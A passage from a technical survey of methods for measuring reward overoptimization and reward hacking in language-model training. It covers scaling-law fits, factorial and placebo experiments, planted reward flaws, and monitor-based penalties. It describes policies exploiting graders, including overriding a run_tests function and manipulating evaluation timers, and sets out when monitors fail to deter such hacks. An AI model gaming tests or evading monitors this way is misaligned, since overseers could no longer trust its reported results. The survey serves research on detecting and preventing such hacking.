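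Weaker optimization also shrinks the gap. In the same example, a run that stops at a proxy gain of 1 has a true gain of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5. Both the gap and the improvement in the answers are half as large. To avoid mistaking weaker optimization for less exploitation, researchers can compare gaps at the same proxy gain, or divide the gap's growth by the proxy gain, which gives 50 percent in both runs.

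Heavy-tailed noise can cause even true reward to fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of quality and error with other distributions. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very high quality, proxy and true reward become negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers.

A fall below the starting level is stronger evidence of a systematic error, at least for best-of-n. Best-of-n favours higher scores, so among answers with the same error it favours the better ones. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the selected answers are therefore at least as good on average as ordinary answers, whatever the distribution of the errors. If the selected answers are worse, the reward model must be overrating bad answers more than good ones. So the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues misses many cases of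 exploitation, but noise alone can't trigger it in best-of-n. The inference is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can damage a policy in other ways.

### Calibrating the gap

The gap between proxy gain and true gain can be compared across two reward models only if their scores are on the same scale. If developers double every score a reward model gives, best-of-n returns the same answers. But a run with a proxy gain of 2 and a true gain of 1 now has a proxy gain of 4, so its gap rises from 1 to 3. A data team that compared its old and new reward models without calibrating their scores could mistake a difference in units for a difference in reward hacking.

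Gao and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each proxy's scores so that its predicted preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on validation pairs. A noisier proxy's predictions have to be less confident, so rescaling shrinks its scores more and probably removes some of the gap that noise would cause.

*Better Call Reward* takes the scale from the training run itself:

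regret gap = proxy gain − c · true gain

where c is the slope of proxy reward against true reward over the first tenth of training. If the proxy gains 2 points for each point of true reward in that period, c is 2 and the regret gap is zero. The measure then registers only later deterioration. It relies on the two rewards rising together at first. If true reward is already falling, c is negative, and every further fall makes the regret gap smaller. This may matter for the paper's own legal-reasoning run, in which accuracy may have declined from the start.

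The paper also tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training steps. The two rewards don't need to be on a common scale for this, but the correlation doesn't measure how much true reward the policy has lost.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues' main experiment used the gold model and proxies described earlier. The gold model labelled every comparison in favour of the answer it scored higher. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of different sizes, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the average proxy and gold scores at each level of optimization.

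One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a small proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single question are noisy, but averages over many questions formed smooth curves.

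The curves are simplest in terms of the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. (The letter d no longer stands for the share of variance, as it did in the discussion of accuracy.) The gain in gold score is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance.

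Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the start. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies had a lower β under both methods, so their gold scores fell less under strong optimization. The size of the policy made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

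In the experiment, comparing gaps early on would have led a researcher to choose the method with the lower gold peak. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

### Noise, extrapolation and the meaning of the coefficients

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, summarized in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

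- **Regressional:** the proxy differs from the goal, so choosing high scores partly means choosing errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimization leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal. Longer answers might be better within the range of the training data and worse beyond it.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
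- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues use this classification to interpret their coefficients. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, gold scores would also rise in proportion to d, but more slowly. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional effects. Normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the β term to extremal effects, meaning failures on answers outside the reward model's training data.

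We can calculate α in the pure-noise case. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. Best-of-n comes close to this limit when n is large. If true reward and noise each have a variance of 1, the proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the proxy gains nearly 2d, where d = √K. Half of that gain is true reward, so α is about 1. Raising α by 10 percent would require the true-reward share of the gain to rise from 50 to about 61 percent, which corresponds to raising pairwise accuracy from 75 to about 78 percent.

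There is only thin evidence that a higher α means a better reward model and a lower β means less exploitation. Gao and colleagues offer their reading as an interpretation and never varied noise and out-of-distribution errors separately. They say that causal effects would look like regressional ones in their data. Heavy-tailed noise could also contribute to the fall that they attribute to extrapolation. And β was lower when they made the reward model larger, so a lower β can result from a better reward model.

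Reading α as a measure of noise in the reward model is especially doubtful for reinforcement learning. A single value of α fitted proxies of every size in reinforcement learning, whereas α changed with proxy size in best-of-n. If α measured noise, it should change with size under both methods. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold gain at d = 1, not a slope. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of natural-log units would change α by an amount that depends on β.

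The reading can be tested by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. If it is right, the fresh data would reduce the losses from extrapolation but not those from noise. If α and β also stay the same after each retraining and the distances add up, dividing a run of length d into k equal stages would raise the final gold score by βd log k.

### Telling the coefficients apart

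For example, in best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, improving each coefficient by 10 percent, one at a time, shows which measurements can distinguish a change in α from a change in β.

| | Place of peak (d) | Height of peak | Gain at d = 0.5 | Gain at d = 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.450 | 1.16 |
| α = 1.1, β = 0.2 | 2.75 | 1.51 (+21%) | 0.500 (+11%) | 1.48 (+27%) |
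| α = 1, β = 0.18 | 2.78 | 1.39 (+11%) | 0.455 (+1%) | 1.36 (+17%) |

*Calculated from the best-of-n formula. A distance of 0.5 lies between n = 2 and n = 3, 2.5 corresponds to n of about 1,400, and 3.16 to n = 60,000.*

The location of the peak barely helps to tell the two cases apart, because it moves outward by 10 percent in one and 11 percent in the other. The height of the peak rises in both. Under light optimization, only the change in α is visible, so an experiment that compared the best of two or three answers would probably miss the lower β.

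The pattern across several levels of optimization is more informative. At distance d, raising α by 0.1 adds 0.1d to the true gain, and lowering β by 0.02 adds 0.02d². Doubling the distance therefore doubles the benefit of a higher α and quadruples the benefit of a lower β. This comparison uses only gold scores, so the scales of the two reward models don't matter.

The early-stopping team in the opening example changes neither coefficient. It stops earlier on the same curve, for instance at d = 2.5 instead of d = 3.16, which raises the true gain from 1.16 to 1.25. A team that changes its reward model gets a new curve, which may be higher at every distance or only at long ones. "Less exploitation" can refer to either change, but only a new curve can raise the best result the team can reach.

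### More data and the height of the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in how α and β depend on M, the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues revised this part of the laws by modelling the peak directly. They predict that the attainable gain grows as √log M when data is the limit.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of training data, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to separate it from √log M, but √log M fitted significantly better with the larger proxies. When they added noise that changed a third of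 the labels, the fit was slightly worse, at between 95 and 96 percent for the two smaller proxies.

The revised law describes how high the peak is but not how steeply the gold score falls afterwards, so it doesn't replace β. The best level of optimization also grows with the amount of data, so a comparison at one fixed KL divergence may measure one model before its peak and the other well past it.

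### Falls from the peak and counts of known exploits

The gold score's fall from its peak seems to be the most direct measure of overoptimization, but its size depends on when training stops. It can also rank two runs differently from the gap between the proxy and gold scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on rewards for meeting written criteria and then tested on questions from other benchmarks. On the medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent. Between steps 400 and 600, the gold score averaged 28.2 percent, 3 points below its peak. On the science task, it averaged 50.4 percent over the same steps, 17 points below its peak of 67.5 percent. Yet the reported proxy–gold gap was larger on the medical task, at 40.3 points compared with 37.2 on the science task.

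The medical gap was already 29 points when the gold score peaked, and the policy had been improving until then. Much of the gap therefore reflects a difference in how strict the two scores are. The fall in the gold score after its peak is a better guide to the harm done by further training, but a run that ends before the peak has no fall, however exploitable its reward model is.

Researchers can avoid both problems by counting how often a policy uses a known exploit. A count requires no common scale and identifies the behaviour itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, 13.9 percent. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models.

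Exploit rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. According to the survey, researchers should report what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made and how they decided that an answer was an exploit. They should also report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The survey cites reports by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that advanced models have exploited visible tests, reused cached answers and manipulated evaluation timers. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their scaling laws might break down for more capable models.

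A count also covers only the exploits that researchers already know about. The policy may stop using one and still overoptimize in other ways. This happened when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) corrected for answer length. The paper studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model. The change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training serves as the implied reward.

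Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, policies performed best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

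Larger models overoptimized less, which seems to contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters. But in direct methods, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so researchers can't separate the two explanations for a gain by changing one model and keeping the other fixed. The accuracy of the implied reward didn't help separate them either, because it had no discernible relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

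DPO tends to make answers longer, and Rafailov and colleagues tested a known correction for this on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the frontier, the best win rate available at each KL divergence. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates than the standard model, but lower unadjusted win rates at low KL divergence. Both models still overoptimized, and the correction may have made the resulting decline in win rate worse.

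A policy can evidently exploit errors other than length. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the training objective compares only the answers in the dataset, so the policy can favour answers outside it. In their simplest example, one label ranks answer A above answer B and another ranks B above A. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B satisfies the objective perfectly, but so does one that puts all its probability on a third answer that nobody has judged.

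## Experiments that divide a gain between the two causes

A team that changes both its reward model and its training method can find out what each change contributed by also testing each one alone. In a factorial experiment, researchers run every combination of the old and new reward model with the old and new optimizer. Here, "optimizer" includes the KL penalty, the stopping point, and anything else in training or selection that doesn't change the scoring rule. The scores in this invented example are the true quality of the final answers out of 100.

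| | Old optimizer | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 50 | 55 |
| New reward model | 56 | 58 |

The total gain is 8 points. If the team changes the reward model first, quality rises from 50 to 56, so the reward model contributes 6 points and the optimizer the other 2. If it changes the optimizer first, the optimizer contributes 5 points and the reward model 3. Averaged over both orders, the reward model's share is 4.5 points and the optimizer's is 3.5.

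The two orders disagree because the changes interact. The interaction is the amount by which the combined gain differs from the sum of the separate gains:

58 − 56 − 55 + 50 = −3

We would expect a negative interaction if both changes prevent the same exploitation. For instance, the new reward model might no longer overrate lists, while the new optimizer stops training before the policy's answers become mostly lists. But a ceiling on quality would have the same effect. If no policy of this size can score much above 58, any two good changes will together gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

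Many papers use a design that takes less compute, the ablation, which removes one component at a time from the finished system. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four such runs for a reward with several terms. Training collapsed when only the main term remained. When the terms no longer depended on a correct answer, training did not collapse but gave worse results. Ablations measure what a component adds when all the others are present. In the invented example, removing the new reward model reduces the 8-point gain by 3 points and removing the new optimizer reduces it by 2, so the two effects add up to only 5. When each change is added alone to the old system, the gains add up to 11.

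### Why no single number is the share

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to assign each one a quantity of the result.

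Lewontin also points out that such a division holds only for the conditions studied, because the share of a trait's variation that appears to be genetic depends on the environments the population lives in. Similarly, the reward model's 6 or 3 points are specific to these two optimizers. Under a much weaker optimizer, a reward model that corrects only rare errors might add nothing, just as a lower β had almost no visible effect at short distances.

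The average over orders is called the Shapley value, after a game theory rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for forecasting models because the shares always add up to the total change and don't depend on an arbitrary order. With two changes, it splits the interaction equally, which gives the reward model 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 points. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but no measurement shows that half of the overlap belongs to each change. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme case in which whichever of two features comes first gets all the credit. The Shapley value would give each feature half the credit, although removing either one alone would lose none of the gain.

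The four scores are more useful than any estimate of each cause's share of the gain. A team that can make only one change can compare the scores of 56 and 55, and one that already uses the new optimizer can expect to gain 3 points from the new reward model.

Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale. Suppose the success rate is 20 percent with neither change, 30 percent with the new reward model alone, 40 percent with the new optimizer alone, and 60 percent with both. The new reward model adds 10 percentage points under the old optimizer and 20 under the new one, which is an interaction of +10 points. But it multiplies the success rate by 1.5 under either optimizer, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios.

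An interaction can also change which reward model is best. Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies with each of four public reward models, running each combination three times. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed from policy to policy, and averaging over policies would have hidden this difference.

Some combinations can't be run. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests a method of transforming reward scores, using several base models and three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The method can't be used with DPO, which has no explicit reward to transform.

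Interactions are also hard to measure, because all four scores contribute noise. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, so does the reward model's average share, but the interaction has a standard error of 2 points, so an interaction of −3 would be indistinguishable from zero. Real runs can be noisier. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on programming problems, using seven pairs of training runs. One penalty led to honest solutions in 21.5 percent of attempts and the other in 16.8 percent, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 11.4 points. An interaction is the difference between two such differences, so its interval would be about 40 percent wider if the runs were independent.

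Even without noise, a factorial experiment measures how much each component contributed to the gain, but not why. The new reward model may have added its 6 points by ranking ordinary answers better, by no longer making one exploitable error, or by spreading its scores more widely and so speeding up training. The new optimizer may have reduced exploitation or simply trained the policy better. Researchers need other experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

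### Comparing curves instead of endpoints

Suppose the old optimizer in the example reached a score of 55 at step 600, then fell to 50 by step 1,000, while the new optimizer reached 55 at step 1,000. The new optimizer may only be slower. To check, researchers can keep the reward model and training method fixed and measure true reward at many levels of optimization pressure. If the new optimizer's true-reward curve is just a stretched version of the old one's, the team could have had the same gain by stopping the old optimizer earlier.

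This sweep is cheap for best-of-n. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), researchers drew 256 answers to each prompt and sorted them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The probability that best-of-n would return the answer of rank i is

P_i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The answer at rank i wins only if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer wins with probability 3/6, the next with 2/6 and the third with 1/6. Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives the expected result for every n from one batch of answers, and all reward models face the same pressure at a given n. The smoothness of the curve can make it look more certain than it is, because every point reuses the same answers. At n = 256, each prompt contributes only one.

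In reinforcement learning, comparing methods at several distances from the starting policy requires testing a saved policy at each distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that restricts the policy to answers for which the reward model's predictions should be valid. The KL penalties failed to prevent overoptimization at fairly short distances, while the new method avoided it at longer ones, so the new method's advantage can't come merely from moving the policy less.

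*Rubric Dropout* includes another check for slow training. It records the full training reward as well as the gold score every 20 steps. If a method reduces the proxy–gold gap but its training reward also lags, it may only have delayed reward hacking.

Reporting only the best point in a sweep tends to overstate true quality and hides any later decline. Averages also hide differences among the highest-scoring answers, which, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), affect optimization most. That paper therefore compares whole distributions of scores.

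### Matching and exchanging reward models

To test whether a reward model helps for some reason other than better ranking, researchers can compare two reward models of equal accuracy under the same optimizer. Any difference between the resulting policies must then come from something other than accuracy. But accuracy depends on which answers the models are tested on, as three of the reward models trained by Razin and colleagues show.

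| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

*Three reward models with nearly equal accuracy on public data (Razin and colleagues).*

A team that matched these reward models on UltraFeedback would miss differences in how well they rank the policy's own answers and how widely they spread their scores, and might attribute any gap in results to exploitation. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A fair match requires equal accuracy on the policy's answers and similar score variance, and even then the two models may differ in the tail.

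Another way to match accuracy is to add random errors to the better model until it is no more accurate than the worse one. This changes the kind of error as well as the amount, because a policy can't learn to exploit random errors the way it can learn to exploit a consistent preference for long answers.

Researchers can also train one policy against the old reward model and another against the new one, then score both policies' answers with both models. If the first policy's gain disappears under the new model, that gain depended on something only the old model rewards.

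Each policy will usually look better under the reward model that trained it, even if the two models are equally good. So if each policy gains 2.0 points under its own model and 1.2 under the other, the result favours neither model. A result in which the new policy gains 1.8 points under the old model, but the old policy gains only 0.9 under the new one, would be more informative. The comparison would still miss errors that both models share, so it also needs an independent judge.

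*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a judge. Four training runs used the same settings but different verifiers to decide which written criteria each answer met. Three language models from different developers then judged the same answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. Both scores used the same prompts, criteria and weights, so none of these could explain a gap between the scores.

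But requiring the judges to be unanimous could explain part of the gap. If each judge independently rejected 5 percent of the criteria that an answer really met, the panel would reject 14 percent, and a gap would appear without any exploitation. Subtracting the starting policy's gap would remove most of this effect. A flaw in the criteria would not show up in either score.

### Planting a flaw and repairing it

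In ordinary training, nobody knows all the errors in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known error. One language model scored each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see how much of a policy's gain came from the bonus.

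A 4-billion-parameter policy, trained on two datasets with each feature in turn, learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and in three of the six cases it began after step 300. Researchers who tested a countermeasure in runs of only 200 steps might credit it with preventing exploitation that would not have started by then anyway.

The repaired-reward control is a run with the same task, data and training, but with the known flaw removed from the reward. It shows what the policy would have learned without that particular flaw. Wang and colleagues included one such control for each dataset. On a benchmark of medical questions, the starting policy scored 42.8.

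| Reward used in training | Score | Change from start | Change from repaired control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw (repaired control) | 47.4 | +4.6 | – |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | +1.6 | −3.0 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | −6.7 | −11.3 |

*Calculated from scores reported by Wang and colleagues.*

Only the self-praise bonus seems to do harm when compared with the starting policy, but all three bonuses seem to when compared with the control, a policy trained without a planted flaw. The control can also show that a flaw probably didn't cause a drop in score. After training on the other dataset, which tests instruction following, the score of the policy rewarded for particular words fell from 10.3 to 9.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. The control's score fell further, to 8.5, so the planted flaw was probably not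 the cause.

The control removes only the flaw researchers know about, and the original judge still has its own biases. A planted flaw is also simpler than most natural ones. A method that works against a fixed bonus for self-praise may fail against a vague preference for confident answers.

The timing of a reward repair also matters, because the repair doesn't necessarily undo behavior the policy has already learned. This is because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average.

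Suppose a group of 16 answers to a programming problem contains 4 hacks and 12 honest failures. The flawed reward gives 3.5 to a hack and 0.5 to a failure.

- Under the flawed reward, the average is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and becomes more likely.
- Under the repaired reward, all 16 answers get 0.5. None is above or below average, so the group has no effect on the policy.
- If a penalty lowers the reward for a hack to −2.5, the average is −0.25. Each hack is 2.25 below it and becomes less likely.

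Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, took a policy that was already hacking in about 24 percent of its training answers and trained it for 40 more steps, giving every hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. In the last ten steps, the hacking rates in the three runs were 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 percent. Penalizing hacks more than ordinary failures eliminated hacking. Such a penalty therefore does more than repair the reward, and a control run with a repaired reward should start before the policy has learned to hack.

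Removing a loophole can also reduce exploitation without improving the policy's work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests trained models on tasks that require tools, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with restricted file access and better-protected evaluation code. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The models received no further training, so the exploit rate fell because they had fewer opportunities to exploit the environment, not because they had become less inclined to do so.

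### Placebo rewards

A placebo reward keeps the training procedure the same but carries no information about the quality being trained. If the policy improves as much with the placebo as with the real reward, neither a better reward model nor less exploitation is needed to explain the gain. This can happen, because some policies improve even when their rewards are random.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) presents a method that divides credit for an agent's success among its individual actions. As a simple placebo, the researchers shuffled the credit between actions, and performance on a set of simulated science tasks fell by 4.0 percentage points. They also gave an older method as much computing time as the new one, and it still trailed by 1.6 to 3.6 points in three environments. So the gain depended on which actions received the credit, and extra computation alone could not explain it.

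A partial placebo rewards only a superficial part of the task. *MCP Bridge* (2025) reports on models trained to choose the right software tool, with one reward for the choice and another for correct formatting. A 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 67.1 percent with the formatting reward alone and 67.4 percent with both. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.4 percent either way. Without the format-only runs, readers would attribute these scores to the tool-choice reward. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each score is the best from several algorithms and the smaller model's two scores come from different algorithms.

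### A coding task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, build on an experiment that the team published in 2025. The earlier experiment combined a planted loophole, a repaired-reward control and monitors of different accuracy. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. *SimHack* (2026), which uses the same task, writes the reward as

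reward = 0.5 · [code compiles] + 3 · [passes the real tests or passes the loophole check]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loophole was that the grader called a function named run_tests, and the policy could write its own version of that function. An answer counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every untreated run, it learned to hack within about 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79 percent of the time. It almost never hacked in the loophole-free baseline, a control with a repaired reward. So training on difficult programming problems doesn't produce this behaviour unless using the loophole increases the reward.

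The team then left the loophole open and added a monitor that took 3 points from any answer it flagged as a hack. In some runs the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In others, the team simulated a monitor of a given accuracy by flipping some of the correct labels at random. The probe was about 80 percent accurate during training, and the policies trained with it didn't hack at all. With a simulated monitor that was 90 percent accurate, the average hacking rate was 15 percent.

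The rewards explain why even a fairly accurate monitor may fail. Let c be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. If every answer compiles, the expected rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3c

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Hacking therefore earns more reward than an honest attempt when c − f < 1 − s. For the simulated 90 percent monitor, c − f = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so hacking earns more on any problem that the policy solves less than 20 percent of the time. The starting policy solved about 20 percent of its attempts at the training problems, which put this monitor close to the point where hacking and honest attempts earn the same reward. In the 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues estimated a solve rate of about 35 percent at the time hacking usually broke out. At that rate, a hack earns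 a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns about 1.25.

The same formula shows that researchers need to hold task difficulty fixed when they compare monitors. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

Accuracy is also a poor basis for matching monitors because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. In the 2025 experiment, a language-model judge correctly classified only half of the answers during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks and still gave some protection when used as a penalty. The probe's success may likewise have depended on which answers it flagged. The team suggested that the probe might have detected early signs of hacking.

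Luck explains the difference equally well. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds, and most runs ended with either no hacking or a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent. The 15 percent average came from one run that hacked and two that did not, so the comparison is between zero hacked runs out of three and one out of three. If exactly one of the six runs was going to hack regardless of its monitor, it had an even chance of being in the simulated monitor's group. Zero out of three is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true probability of hacking as high as 63 percent per run. Even if all three runs had hacked in one condition and none in the other, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.10.

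Monitors that used the correct labels reduced hacking to about 1 percent or less, and the policies trained with them solved more test problems than the loophole-free baseline did. A repaired-reward control is therefore not always an upper limit on what a countermeasure can achieve. The penalty can't fully explain the gain, because the policies also beat the baseline when the team discarded flagged answers without penalizing them. The team suggested that subtler forms of the same behaviour might persist without the loophole, or that hacking might be associated with poor reasoning in general. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test compared average scores across problems and didn't account for variation between training runs, so a few lucky runs could also be responsible.

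The penalties changed only the reward, so they show that a better scoring rule can be enough to prevent exploitation. Discarding flagged answers changes which answers the policy learns from but not how they are scored, so it counts as a change of optimizer. With correct labels, it also prevented nearly all hacking, but it relied on a monitor to find the hacks. The experiment doesn't show whether early stopping would have done as well. Untreated runs began to hack at around step 80 to 100, so stopping at step 80 might have prevented most of the hacking, but the policy would have missed 120 steps of learning. A factorial experiment would have tested early stopping with and without a monitor.

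In the 2026 version, Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per condition and 400 training steps, and the ranking reversed. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy now did at least as well as probes and judges that were equally or more accurate. Wong and colleagues also simulated a monitor with 50 percent accuracy, which serves as a placebo. It flags half of all answers regardless of content, so it lowers the expected reward of hacks and honest attempts equally.

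The reversal may come from a difference between the probes, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was only luck. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks from similar programming problems, while the main 2026 probe was trained on other kinds of task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the coding task itself, it again suppressed hacking. The new comparison is better evidence that accuracy measured before training doesn't determine how well a monitor works. Real monitors' errors followed patterns that the policy could exploit, unlike random errors. Ten runs per monitor are too few to detect small differences. If no run hacks under one monitor, at least five out of ten must hack under the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

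### Which rival explanations each design excludes

| Design | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial experiment | Only the other component produced the gain | Why a component helped, and whether a ceiling caused the interaction |
| Sweep of optimization pressure | The new method only stopped earlier or trained more slowly | Whether a higher curve comes from better ranking or fewer exploitable errors |
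| Reward models matched on accuracy | The new model ranks the matched answers better | Differences in accuracy on other answers, in the tail or in the spread of scores |
| Scoring each policy's answers with the other's reward model | The gain exists only under the reward model used in training | Errors that both reward models share |
| Planted flaw | The policy exploited some other, unidentified error | Whether natural flaws behave in the same way |
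| Repaired-reward control | The task or the training procedure caused the change, and not the flaw | Flaws that nobody has identified |
| Placebo reward | Any similar training, or the extra computation, would have produced the gain | Whether the real reward helped through better ranking or less exploitation |

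## Whether the measure of true reward can be trusted

All of these experiments compare policies by their true reward, which researchers can only estimate, using a gold reward model, a language-model judge, human raters, an answer key or a suite of tests. If the evaluator shares some of the proxy's errors, a policy that exploits those errors will appear to have improved.

Suppose an evaluator adds one point for every 50 extra words in an answer. Method A improves quality by 3 points without changing length, while method B improves quality by 1 point and adds 200 words. A's score rises by 3 points and B's by 1 + 200/50 = 5, so the evaluator ranks the worse method higher.

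If the proxy favours length to the same degree as the evaluator, the proxy–gold gap doesn't reveal the error. Method B gains 5 points on both the proxy and the evaluator, so its gap doesn't grow, even though 4 of those points come from exploiting the length bias. If a team removed the length bias from its reward model, moving from B to A, its measured gain would fall from 5 points to 3, and it might abandon the fix.

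Errors that affect every policy equally do less harm. For pass-or-fail judgments, let s be the share of answers that are correct, m the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured success = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Suppose an evaluator rejects a fraction m of true successes and accepts a fraction f of failures. If m and f are the same for two policies, the measured difference in success rate is 1 − m − f times the true difference. With m at 5 percent and f at 20 percent, the measured gain is three quarters of the true gain, and the evaluator ranks the policies correctly. But f can rise as a policy learns what the evaluator accepts. If the true success rate falls from 50 to 45 percent while f rises from 20 to 35 percent and m stays the same, the measured success rate rises from 57.5 to 62 percent.

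*Rubric Dropout* similarly distinguishes two kinds of error in its gold judge. A fixed bias shifts the whole gold curve, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, but errors that change with the policy could. The paper therefore also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's answers changed. Both analyses suggested that the gold score fell because the answers became formulaic, not because the gold judge was at fault.

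### Gold reward models

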